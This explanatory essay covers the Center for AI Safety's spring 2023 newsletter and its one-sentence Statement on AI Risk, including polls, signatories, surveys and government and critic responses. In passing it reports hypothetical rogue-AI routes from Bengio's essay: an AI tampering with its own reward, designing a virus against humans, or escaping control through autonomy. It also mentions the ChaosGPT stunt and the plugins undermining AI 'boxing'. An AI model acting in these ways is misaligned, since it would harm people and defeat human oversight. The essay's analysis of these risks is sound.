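# The Center for AI Safety and the Statement on AI Risk, April to June 2023

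## The Center for AI Safety and its newsletter in spring 2023

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is a San Francisco nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from artificial intelligence. It started a public newsletter in April 2023. On 30 May it published a 22-word statement that ranks the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI scientists signed it, as did the heads of three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In June CAIS released a long paper on how AI could cause a catastrophe. The newsletter is the best guide to what CAIS was telling the public in the weeks before the statement made it famous.

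Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher, and Oliver Zhang founded CAIS in 2022. Its tax filing for that year, which the data site Intellispect reproduces, lists five employees and spending of $816,760. Hendrycks worked full time as president, and Zhang worked five hours a week as treasurer. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #28* (2023), a review of its year, lists three lines of work: research, field-building (drawing more people into AI safety) and advocacy. In 2022 CAIS mostly did field-building, through projects that were not aimed at the general public. It ran a workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and a contest to detect "trojans", hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model. It also launched a fellowship for philosophers.

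The center's largest known funder was Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with a programme on risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety* lists $5,160,000 for general support in November 2022. Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, has a page also titled *Center for AI Safety*, which lists $1,433,000 in February 2023 for the philosophy fellowship, a workshop and contest prizes. Good Ventures lists another $4,025,729 for April, bringing the total to $10.6 million in six months. In October 2023 Open Philanthropy recommended what it called an "exit grant" of $1,866,559 to cover about one more year of operations.

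CAIS and its funders describe the danger in three overlapping terms that differ in how much is lost. A catastrophic risk is the risk of an event with devastating consequences for vast numbers of people. An engineered pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would count, even if the survivors rebuilt everything within a century. An existential risk is the risk of a catastrophe from which humanity could not recover. A worldwide dictatorship whose AI surveillance made revolt permanently impossible would qualify, even if nobody died. Extinction risk, the narrowest of the three, covers only existential catastrophes that kill everyone, as a virus could.

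The newsletter appeared during a busy few months for AI. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Later in March the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, published an open letter (the pause letter) asking for a six-month halt to training the largest AI models. The signatories included Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, the method behind modern AI. At the start of May Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Yann LeCun, announced that he had left Google and could speak freely about the dangers of AI. The Center for AI Safety reported in its 2 May newsletter that part of him regretted his life's work.

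### Twelve issues in eleven weeks

CAIS sent out the first issue of its newsletter on 10 April 2023 with the promise "No technical background required," which it has repeated ever since. The list of issues on a discussion forum, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* (2023), shows a new one almost every Tuesday until number 12 on 27 June, each taking roughly four to seven minutes to read. The pace then slowed to about two issues a month, and number 33 came out in April 2024. At the end of 2023, CAIS counted over 7,500 subscribers to this newsletter and a more technical one combined. By May 2026, the *AI Safety Newsletter* alone had over 23,000.

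The newsletter covered policy throughout the spring. Issue 5 covered a White House meeting with AI companies, issue 7 the Senate hearings on AI, and issue 12 the proposals a US agency had received after asking the public how to regulate AI. The newsletter also covered loss of control from the second week on. In April it described ChaosGPT, a stunt in which someone told an AI agent (a system that acts on its own towards a goal) to destroy humanity. In May it covered Hinton's warnings and Bengio's proposal to ban AI agents. By the end of June, CAIS was reconsidering "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, especially power.

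CAIS gave present harms less space of their own and tended to treat them as early signs of something larger. Number 4 is typical. Meta had shared its language model LLaMA only with approved researchers, and within a week somebody posted it publicly. CAIS drew the lesson that developers do not yet know how to share models securely. A man killed himself after six weeks of conversation with a chatbot, and CAIS took the case as evidence that a system can change a person's beliefs without being programmed to persuade. This is a reasonable way to read an incident, but a reader who cared mainly about leaks or chatbots as problems for today would have found that CAIS always moved on to larger concerns.

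In *AI Safety Newsletter #1*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) discussed ChatGPT plugins, add-ons that let the chatbot browse the web, run code and operate software such as Gmail. Before plugins, the chatbot only produced text, and a person had to carry out any action. Plugins did the opposite of one well-known proposal for controlling advanced AI, which was to keep it in a "box" with written text as its only output. CAIS added that less safe models could use the same plugin system.

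CAIS also saw a race between OpenAI and Anthropic. About a week after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic connected its model to Zapier, a service that links over 5,000 apps, and CAIS thought OpenAI had likely forced Anthropic to act. The only evidence it gave was the timing. A week is a short time to build such a connection, so any pressure may have affected the launch date more than the decision to build it.

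The last item in issue 1 was about jobs. *GPTs are GPTs*, a paper from March 2023, estimated that 80% of American workers could use language models for at least a tenth of their tasks, with educated and well-paid workers the most exposed. Adding tools like plugins raised the share of exposed jobs from 14% to 46%. The paper estimated only what the technology could affect and did not address whether employers would or should use it.

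### The polls

The newsletter's first issue opened with opinion surveys, citing figures of 46% from YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) and 55% from Monmouth University (2023). CAIS continued to use surveys to make its case. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) cited a figure of 61% from a survey by Ipsos (2023) for Reuters.

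| Pollster | Date and sample (US adults) | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 3 April 2023; 20,810 | How concerned are you that AI might cause "the end of the human race on Earth"? | 19% very, 27% somewhat |
| Monmouth University | 26–30 January 2023; 805, by telephone | Do you favour a federal agency for AI, like the one for drugs and medical devices? | 55% favour, 41% oppose |
| Monmouth University | the same | How worried are you that AI "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race"? | 25% very, 30% somewhat |
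| Ipsos | 9–15 May 2023; 4,415, online | Do you agree that AI's uncontrollable effects "could be so harmful that it may risk the future of humankind"? | 26% strongly, 35% somewhat |

The 55% that CAIS cited from Monmouth was the figure on regulation, and the other 55% figure matched it by coincidence. CAIS's paraphrases of the remaining two polls were stronger than the questions. YouGov asked about a possibility, but the newsletter reported concern "that AI will cause" the end of humanity. The Ipsos statement contains both "could" and "may", but the press release said that 61% of Americans "believe AI threatens humanity's future". Reuters had made the same change in its headline, which Daily Maverick reprinted as *AI threatens humanity's future, say 61% of Americans* (2023). The Ipsos format also encourages agreement, because the statement assumes that AI will have uncontrollable effects,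 and people who have no firm view tend to agree with what a pollster reads to them.

The YouGov figure has received the most scrutiny, much of it from YouGov itself. The April question came right after one that quoted the pause letter's phrase about "profound risks to society and humanity", which could have primed respondents. So YouGov ran a second poll of 1,000 citizens a few days later, moved the pause question after the extinction questions, and let respondents say that AI could not possibly end the human race, which one in ten did. The share who were "very" or "somewhat" concerned was again 46%. In a November poll of 1,989 adults, it was 43%.

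The worry therefore persists when the question is reworded, but it is less clear how deep it goes. In the second poll AI came fifth among nine possible causes of extinction, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%), and a quarter of respondents were concerned about an alien invasion. Fewer people (43%) were concerned about human extinction in general than about extinction by AI, which is inconsistent, because extinction in general includes extinction by AI. YouGov's explanation is that naming a cause makes people more likely to express concern. The question "how concerned are you" also mixes how likely people think an event is with how bad it would be, so someone who thinks extinction extremely unlikely can still answer "very".

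Pollsters' findings differ on which age groups worry more. YouGov found that 60% of adults under 30 were concerned, against 30% of those 65 and over. Monmouth University reported the reverse, with 61% of those 55 and over worried against 46% of those under 35, but its own release describes worry as decreasing with age, so the numbers may have been swapped. CAIS's press release referred to "growing public sentiment" but cited a single Ipsos poll, which cannot show growth. Monmouth University did find a rise, from 44% in 2015 to 55% in 2023.

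Issue 1 of the newsletter also reported a 2022 survey of AI researchers, 48% of whom saw at least a 10% chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". That wording describes existential risk in the broad sense, but CAIS illustrated it with an aeroplane whose engineers fear it may "crash and kill everyone", an analogy for extinction only.

### Rules and rivals

The newsletter's third issue, on 25 April, covered what governments might do about AI. The Center for AI Safety pointed out that American regulators approve aeroplane designs and test drugs, but that nothing similar existed for AI. The White House and the standards agency NIST had published principles, which companies were free to ignore. Senator Chuck Schumer was circulating a draft framework among experts. In Europe, the debate was about which systems the AI Act should cover. The draft listed eight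 high-risk uses, such as hiring and criminal justice, but a model like ChatGPT didn't fit this list because people can use it for almost anything. Hendrycks had joined more than 50 experts in a letter asking the EU to cover general-purpose systems as well.

China had just proposed rules that went further than anything in the West, including security assessments and legal responsibility for harm. CAIS cited them to answer the common objection that regulation would let China catch up. If China restrains its own developers, the West loses less by restraining its own. This argument holds only to the extent that China enforces such rules, which were still proposals at the time.

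The second half of the issue was about companies. Former OpenAI staff had founded Anthropic because they were concerned that products were taking priority over safety. Anthropic was now telling investors that it would spend a billion dollars over 18 months on a model ten times as capable as the best then available. Musk was preparing a new AI company. Google merged its two AI laboratories, DeepMind and Google Brain, to move faster. CAIS was unsure whether the merger was bad for safety. It thought that depended on which laboratory's leaders had more influence, and noted that Google Brain had never had a safety team.

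Its general point was that safety takes money and time, so competition can push even a careful company to cut back on it. Six weeks later, *AI Safety Newsletter #9* reported a counter-argument by the researcher Katja Grace. She compared AI developers to people on thin ice with treasure on the far shore. Anyone who sprints may drown along with the others, so even a selfish person should walk. Her argument depends on what developers believe, because a company that thinks the danger is small, or that a rival will bring it about anyway, still has a reason to rush.

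### Bengio on rogue AI

CAIS published *AI Safety Newsletter #8* on 30 May, the same day as the statement. The issue led with *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, an essay Bengio had posted earlier that month, and also covered a Google DeepMind proposal for testing models for extreme risks and a set of OpenAI grants. Bengio defines a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways "catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans", and he sets out his reasoning almost like a proof.

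Bengio starts from two hypotheses. The first is that machines can reach human-level intelligence, because brains are biological machines. He argues that anyone who denies this must believe either in something supernatural or that intelligence depends on the material it runs on. The second is that a computer able to learn as well as a human would soon be ahead, because it can copy itself to many machines, pool what the copies learn, and read the whole internet. Since researchers already know how to train systems that pursue goals, these hypotheses lead to his first claim, that someone could build a superintelligent AI with goals of its own. His second claim is that such a system is potentially rogue unless its goals strictly include the well-being of humanity and the biosphere. It follows, as his third claim, that someone could build a rogue AI once the principles of superintelligence are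 known.

Much of this is true almost by definition, as Bengio says of the second claim. The hard step is from "could" to "would", an objection he raises himself. He answers that nobody yet knows how to make an AI's goals match what people intend (alignment) well enough, that a small mismatch grows with the gap in power, and that there are several routes to disaster. A person who wants mass death could build a rogue AI deliberately, and even a perfect method of alignment would not stop someone who declines to use it. An AI told to fix climate change might identify humans as the main obstacle and design a virus against them. A system might learn to tamper with its own reward and then protect that reward above everything, like a laboratory animal that presses a pleasure lever until it starves. Finally, competition would favour the more autonomous systems. Bengio cites Hendrycks's paper on natural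 selection among AIs for this last route, so CAIS was partly reporting its own director's argument.

He first proposes a ban on giving autonomy to systems more capable than GPT-4, backed by treaties like those on nuclear arms. He prefers AI that answers questions and takes no actions. He rejects a remedy that others had considered, a global dictatorship with constant surveillance, because he thinks it would mostly work to keep itself in power.

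The newsletter summarizes the routes and most of the remedies fairly, but it drops the word "potentially" from the definition. It also omits Bengio's objections to his own argument and his plain remark that such dangerous AI systems did not yet exist. The summary therefore presents a more confident argument than he wrote. This version also reached some journalists. *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), by the German broadcaster DW, noted that the statement did not explain what the risks were or how to reduce them, and used CAIS's summary of Bengio for both.

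## What the statement says and who signed it

The statement is one sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." As DW noted, it explains neither the risks nor the remedies. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) left the remedies out on purpose. *Statement on AI Risk*, the CAIS web page that hosts the sentence, has a short preamble on why CAIS published it but does not define its terms.

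The phrase "risk of extinction" presupposes some risk but doesn't specify how large it is. Someone who fears a permanent dictatorship run with AI, but doubts that AI could kill everyone, has no strict reason to sign. "From AI" is broad. It covers both a system that escapes human control and a person who uses AI to design a virus, and it could refer to today's systems or to much later ones. In its press release, the Center for AI Safety narrowed this to "advanced, future AI systems".

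The phrase "a global priority" means one priority among several. The word "global" implies that every country has a stake, but the statement includes no task for any government, company or international body.

The word "alongside" groups AI with pandemics and nuclear war without ranking them. A person could think nuclear war ten times as dangerous as AI and still sign, as long as they thought both should be priorities. The wording is easily read as a claim that the dangers are equally large, and CAIS encouraged that reading with a headline that put AI "on Scale with Nuclear War". *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023), in the New York Times, used the phrase "on a par". The words "such as" also allow for other risks, including climate change, and professors who study it were among the signatories.

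A signatory therefore takes no position on how likely extinction is, when it might come, how it would happen, what would prevent it or who should act.

### Who could sign it

Someone who puts the risk of extinction from AI at 1% could sign the statement. A 1% chance of losing all of the roughly 8 billion people alive amounts to about 80 million expected deaths. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes the general point that an unlikely event can be as worrying as a likely one if it is severe enough.

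This arithmetic alone can't show that a risk should be a priority, because it makes even a tiny probability look large. A 0.01% chance still comes to 800,000 expected deaths. It also matters whether anybody can reduce the risk. A safety programme that cut the risk from 1% to 0.9% would save 8 million lives in expectation. If no programme could reduce it at all, the same money would save nobody and would be better spent on a far smaller danger that vaccines could halve. So a person could think extinction by AI quite likely and still refuse to sign the statement because she believes that nothing would help.

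An opponent of a pause could also sign. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed while competing to build stronger systems. David Krueger, the AI researcher who first proposed the statement, has since called for a global shutdown of advanced AI development in *Rogue AI is already here* (Krueger, 2026). Both positions are consistent with the statement, as is the view that pandemics matter more than AI, provided the person still considers AI a priority.

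People with very different estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe signed the same one-sentence statement. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects published figures of 10% from Vitalik Buterin, who founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, 20% from Bengio and over 80% from Hendrycks. Yann LeCun, who did not sign, puts the chance at under 0.01%. These figures are only roughly comparable, because some cover only extinction and others include permanent loss of power.

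### One sentence in place of a letter

Krueger, who was at the University of Cambridge in 2023, suggested a single sentence instead of a longer letter because he thought more people would agree to it. In his essay *Facing AI Extinction*, from that spring, he asks why so few AI researchers spoke about the danger. When he entered the field, he assumed they had good reasons not to worry. Ten years later, he thought the reasons were mostly cultural. After several rounds of hype that came to nothing, researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded, and when outsiders raised the question, they dismissed it as science fiction. He also writes that many of them did not know the arguments.

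*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, supports that last claim. It found that many had limited exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. This explains some of the silence, but critics' unfamiliarity with an argument doesn't make the argument sound.

Hendrycks wanted the statement to unite experts who disagreed about the particular risks and about what to do. A longer statement would have given them more to disagree with. He told Roose that CAIS had not wanted to push "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", because a list like that "dilutes the message". The pause letter had asked for one specific measure, and few people at the leading AI companies signed it. The CAIS statement proposed no measures, so a legislator who agreed with it would not learn from it what to put in a bill.

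The organisers first showed the sentence to a few well-known experts, including Hinton. It then spread to several of the large AI companies, where some employees signed it. CAIS confirmed each signature by email or personal contact. A 2024 copy of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* shows that CAIS used a form to ask later signers for a work email address, a title and an affiliation, and sent a verification email before adding their names. This is a good check against forged signatures, but it doesn't show what signatories took the sentence to mean.

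### Common knowledge

CAIS wrote in the preamble that it wanted to make the most severe risks easier to talk about and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took them seriously. Something is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on.

Ten researchers in one laboratory might all privately worry that AI could cause human extinction. Each would speak up at a meeting if she expected at least three colleagues to back her, but each thinks she is almost alone. Nobody speaks, and each takes the others' silence as a sign that they are not worried. If the director tells each researcher in confidence that all ten worry, she still doesn't know that her colleagues have been told. She may expect them to keep quiet for fear of looking foolish, so she keeps quiet too. If the director instead pins a list of all ten names to the wall, each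 researcher reads it and sees the others reading it, so each can count on support.

The 2022 survey that CAIS cited in its first newsletter had already shown that such worries were common among AI researchers. But the survey was anonymous, so a researcher couldn't learn from it whether her supervisor or chief executive was worried, as she could from a list of names. Hendrycks had this in mind when he called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private. He said that even people in AI believed there were just "a handful of doomers".

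The description fits some signatories better than others. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had told a Senate subcommittee earlier in May that the technology could "go quite wrong", so he had little left to reveal by signing. The list also gave researchers who thought the danger was overblown no way to register their view, so CAIS made only the worry common knowledge.

### The signatories

Roose counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers among the signatories at launch. The best-known were Hinton and Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists in the world, and three chief executives: Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Executives from Microsoft and Google signed too.

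The Center for AI Safety's press release emphasized that signatories had written standard textbooks. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the one on AI, both signed, as did Andrew Barto, who co-wrote the one on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and two people who co-wrote the one on deep learning. Other signatories had worked on famous systems, including David Silver on the Go program AlphaGo and Ilya Sutskever on every version of GPT. The press release lists Bengio under three headings (textbook author, Turing Award winner and most-cited scientist), which makes the group look slightly larger than it was. A third Turing Award winner, Martin Hellman, won for his work in cryptography.

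Some signatories worked outside AI. CAIS listed professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology, along with philosophers, legal scholars and a former president of Estonia. They know more than most computer scientists about how governments handle large dangers, but their signatures carry less weight than Hinton's on whether AI is such a danger.

Meta was the most conspicuous absence. CAIS pointed out that neither the company's leaders nor LeCun, who led its AI research, had signed. By 2024 the list included one research scientist from Meta AI.

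Chinese researchers were listed prominently. Loosley (2023), in *Hundreds sign statement "AI is a doomsday extinction-level risk"*, copied the top of the page to an Australian mailing list on 31 May. Three of the first 14 names were academics at Chinese institutions: Ya-Qin Zhang, a dean at Tsinghua University; Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences; and Xianyuan Zhan, an assistant professor at Tsinghua. Zhan was listed above Russell and Norvig, which suggests that CAIS arranged the list partly to show that the concern was international. The 2024 copy also includes a research director at SenseTime and a scientist at ByteDance, both Chinese technology companies, but its most prominent names include no head of a leading Chinese AI company.

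CAIS has kept changing the page, so today's version doesn't reliably show who signed in May 2023. For example, Bill Gates and the congressman Ted Lieu are now among the first ten names, but neither was there when Loosley made his copy.

### What other AI researchers think

The signatures showed that some of the most accomplished people in AI worried about extinction, so the concern was not limited to outsiders. It is harder to say how common the worry was among their colleagues, because nobody outside CAIS knows how many people declined an invitation, and the invitations spread through networks of people who knew each other.

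*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites the list of signatories as evidence of a "broad consensus in the field" about the threat from misaligned AI. But a few hundred self-selected signatories cannot establish a consensus, and the statement does not mention misalignment.

Self-selection can greatly distort a survey result. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience at a Harvard event on the subject a question about extinction or severe disempowerment. Before the event, the median answer was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who had answered a nearly identical question in 2023. The two years between the surveys may account for part of the gap, but much of it probably comes from who chooses to attend such an event.

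That 5% comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). Unlike the statement, this survey had a sampling frame, a list of the whole population it was supposed to represent. The list included everyone the team could contact who had published in the previous year at six leading AI venues, about 20,000 people. In October 2023, 2,778 of them took part, 15% of those who received an invitation. The team split them at random among three wordings of the extinction question.

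| What might cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. All three wordings include disempowerment, so the figures for extinction alone would be the same or lower. The median for a disaster caused by losing control of AI was twice the median for a disaster from AI of any kind, even though the first can't be more likely than the second. Each person saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the wording plainly affects the answer. Grace and colleagues cite a more extreme case, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from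 AI differed almost a millionfold depending on how the question was put, with much lower figures from people who had first seen the odds of some other rare events.

In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, objected that asking such questions promotes the idea of an existential threat. Other critics suspected that worried researchers were more willing to take part. In *FAQ*, Grace answers this second criticism well. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and people who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median, 5%. In the journal version, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) add that most demographic groups responded at similar rates.

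Her reply answers Dietterich less well. If people who can barely remember thinking about a subject give the same figure as everybody else, that figure may mean little more than "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". Grace treats the numbers as rough estimates and thinks they are mainly useful for disproving the old assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried.

The survey comes closer to the statement on priorities, where 70% of respondents thought society should give AI safety research more priority than it did. They were as divided as the signatories on the pace of AI, with 35% saying slower progress would be best for humanity, 38% preferring faster progress and 27% the current speed. Hendrycks's decision to leave out remedies looks sensible, because a call for a slowdown would have lost many researchers who supported more work on safety.

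O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) give a calmer picture in *What are AI researchers worried about?*. In summer 2024 they invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses. They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" rather than asking for probabilities. Only 3.4% named existential risk, compared with 10.6% for malicious use, 8.8% for misinformation and 7.1% for jobs. Another 4% named alignment and control. The response rate was low, at about 4% counting only the analysed responses.

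They present the result as a corrective to the focus on long-term dangers, and it does show that extinction was rarely foremost in researchers' minds. But it doesn't contradict the 5% median. Someone can see a 5% chance of disaster and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. That person could also sign the statement, which calls reducing the risk of extinction "a global priority", not the top one.

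Newer surveys cover catastrophes smaller than extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025, letting them see each other's reasoning and revise their answers. Assuming no new safety measures, the experts saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years from each of 18 of the 24 kinds of AI risk, with the highest estimate, 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. But "catastrophe" here could mean a million deaths or just $100 billion in losses, so these estimates provide very little evidence about the chance of extinction.

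The most recent figures come from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of a standing panel in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 2% chance that, by 2100, AI would cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of humanity dies within a five-year period, if AI remains merely a capable assistant to human workers. The estimate was 10% if AI can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work by 2030.

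The panel also estimated the danger from all causes together, which provides the best available evidence on whether AI belongs "alongside" the other risks the statement names. For a scenario of rapid progress, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI, and for slow progress about 30%. Either way, these experts would place AI among the largest threats of the century, as the signatories did in 2023. Their estimates for extinction would have to be lower, since a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity leaves more than seven billion people alive.

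## How governments, the press and critics responded

The New York Times, CNN, Fox News, Bloomberg News and the BBC all covered the statement, according to the Center for AI Safety a week later. At 22 words, the statement was short enough to print in full, so most readers saw it rather than a summary. The stories around it were often more alarming. *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI* (Hayward, 2023), in the New Statesman, opened with "We could all die."

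Headlines mostly credited the warning to executives. The New York Times named "industry leaders", the Washington Post "tech leaders" and Ars Technica "OpenAI execs", but The Verge put researchers first. More than 100 professors of AI had also signed. A person who read only headlines would have thought that the companies were warning about their own products, which made it easy to suspect the companies' motives.

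### Sunak and the White House

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, shared the statement on Twitter and wrote, "The government is looking very carefully at this." STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI* also quotes him telling broadcasters that people would be concerned by the reports and that he wanted them "to be reassured", but he promised no particular measure.

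The White House was more guarded. CAIS wrote that the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, had "laughed at the notion of extinction risks from AI" a few months earlier, and that the administration was now "striking a different tune". At a briefing on 30 March, Peter Doocy of Fox News quoted a researcher who thought that without an indefinite pause in AI development "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked Jean-Pierre whether she agreed that this "does not sound good". The White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), records that reporters laughed, then she did, and that she told Doocy his delivery was "quite something".

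Karine Jean-Pierre laughed at least partly at how Peter Doocy phrased his question, and moments later she said, "We are taking this very seriously." *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks* (Asher, 2023) omits that remark. The claim Doocy quoted was much stronger than the CAIS statement, which refers only to a risk.

On 30 May a reporter asked her whether President Biden agreed that AI posed an extinction risk on the level of nuclear war and a pandemic. Nobody laughed this time, but she didn't say whether he agreed. She said that AI was one of the most powerful technologies of the time, that the country had to mitigate its risks before it could seize the opportunities, and that companies had to make sure their products were safe before release. The first two points closely follow the opening of a federal research plan published a week earlier by NITRD, the government's programme for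 coordinating computing research. Biden had made the third on 4 April, in the White House's *Remarks by President Biden in Meeting with the President's Council of Advisors* (2023). According to the White House transcript, she also described the statement as a letter from "Elon Musk and CEOs". Musk had signed the pause letter in March but did not sign the statement.

The next day a reporter asked John Kirby, the National Security Council's spokesman, whether the council took the warning seriously. According to the White House's record, Kirby said AI held both promise and peril, mentioned a recent White House meeting with technology executives, and concluded, "So, yes, we're taking this extremely seriously." On 1 June, USA Today reported that Biden had warned that AI could "overtake human thinking". The tone had changed since March, but none of these responses included a new policy.

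### Checking the dates

CAIS told its readers about two more signs that policymakers were paying attention: the federal research plan and a meeting between Sunak and AI companies. Both came before the statement.

The White House's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* sets priorities for federally funded AI research. One paragraph lists long-term risks, including "the existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence" (AI as capable as a person across most mental work). It also covers problems that could arise as AI becomes entangled in daily life, and systems that learn to hit a numerical target without doing the task. The plan describes these risks as hard to quantify and calls for more research on them. CAIS was therefore right that the plan calls for research on existential risk, though it does so only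 briefly and alongside other problems.

NITRD dates the plan to 23 May, a week before CAIS published the statement. Officials drew on public comments that the government had requested, so they were probably already working on the plan when Jean-Pierre laughed in March. The contrast CAIS drew between the laugh and the plan may reflect the difference between a press secretary and specialists elsewhere in the same administration.

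Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May, six days before the statement. According to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". LBC's *‘Guardrails’ will be put in place to regulate growth of AI* (2023) reported that he had already promised "guardrails" on 18 May. In its newsletter of 6 June, CAIS wrote that both the meeting and the statement had taken place "last week". Sunak had correctly said "last week" of the meeting at the end of May, but repeating the phrase a week later made the meeting look like part of the response to the statement.

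The statement therefore can't have caused either event. By late May, other sources, including the chief executives who were about to sign it, were already telling governments about existential risk.

### The summit at Bletchley Park

The statement played a clearer role in Britain's AI Safety Summit. On 7 June, eight days after CAIS published it, the UK government announced the summit and said that "dozens of leading experts" (in fact hundreds) had warned the week before that AI could endanger humanity as pandemics or nuclear weapons might. On 26 October, a week before the summit, Sunak quoted the whole statement in a speech, which the government published as *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023).

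Ministers used the statement to justify the summit, but it is less clear whether the statement caused it. Eight days passed between the statement and the summit's announcement, which is very little time to plan an international meeting. On 24 May, before the statement was published, the government was already describing Britain as well placed to lead international discussion of AI safety. The statement could have affected the decision to hold a summit, its timing, or only the way ministers explained it.

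Sunak spoke first of weapons, terrorism and crime, and called loss of control over AI one of "the most unlikely but extreme cases". He said people did not need to lose sleep over it yet. Chan (2023) reported for the Associated Press that in the same speech he warned against regulating too quickly. Computer Weekly quotes him asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not fully understand. Quoting the statement in full did not commit him to legislating, because it does not ask for a law.

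He did announce an AI Safety Institute, which would test new models for risks ranging from bias and misinformation to the most extreme. The institute grew out of a taskforce with £100 million in initial funding, which the government had mentioned on 24 May. At the summit on 1 and 2 November, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration. It warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models but did not mention extinction.

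### The distraction objection

Critics including Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, and Timnit Gebru, a former co-leader of Google's AI ethics team, thought that talk of extinction drew attention away from harms AI was already causing. Human Rights Watch staff made a similar case. MIT Technology Review reported in June 2023 that Gebru objected to hearing warnings of extinction from the "same people who have poured billions of dollars into these companies".

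Critics argue that warnings about extinction do harm because the public and lawmakers have limited attention, and the warnings divert it from problems such as discrimination and misinformation. They say those problems are real and well documented, while extinction is speculative.

Hendrycks rejected the second premise. He said that societies can manage several risks at once, and that "it's not 'either/or' but 'yes/and.'" He was right that they can, but the critics worried that in practice they would not.

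CAIS gave a more practical answer on 5 June, when it endorsed several proposals from AI ethics groups. Two came from the AI Now Institute, which Whittaker had co-founded. One would make developers legally liable for harm their systems cause, such as copyright infringement or help with a chemical weapon. The other would let people override an AI system's decisions. These measures would help with both present and future dangers, which removes at least some of the supposed competition between them. But endorsing a proposal takes little effort, and CAIS's newsletter that spring had mostly treated present harms as signs of something worse to come.

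Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the second premise. Their 2025 paper in the journal PNAS, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to select convenient results afterwards. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits, and then answered questions about their concerns. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they saw.

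This is good evidence that a few headlines do not crowd out ordinary readers' other worries. But attention is more limited than worry. A respondent can say she is very concerned about every risk on a list, while a parliamentary committee that spends a morning on superintelligence has less time for biased hiring software. Months of coverage might also have effects that a single survey would miss.

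Britain's institute originally had bias in its remit. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias. The critics could fairly cite this as one case of serious risks displacing ordinary ones. However, the new focus was on security and crime, so extinction was not the only other risk competing for the institute's attention.

### The self-interest objection

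In *AI Doomerism Is a Decoy*, published in the Atlantic three days after the statement, Matteo Wong suggested that AI companies stood to gain from the warning. Brian Merchant had made a related argument in the Los Angeles Times in March, before the statement, that fearful talk was a way of selling AI.

A company could benefit from the warning in two ways. A product that might end the world sounds extremely powerful, which could attract customers and investors. The warning could also lead to regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to restrain them. For instance, a licence that costs millions of dollars would be a nuisance to OpenAI but could keep a small competitor out of the market. If executives have these reasons to sign whether or not they believe the warning, their signatures are weak evidence of the danger.

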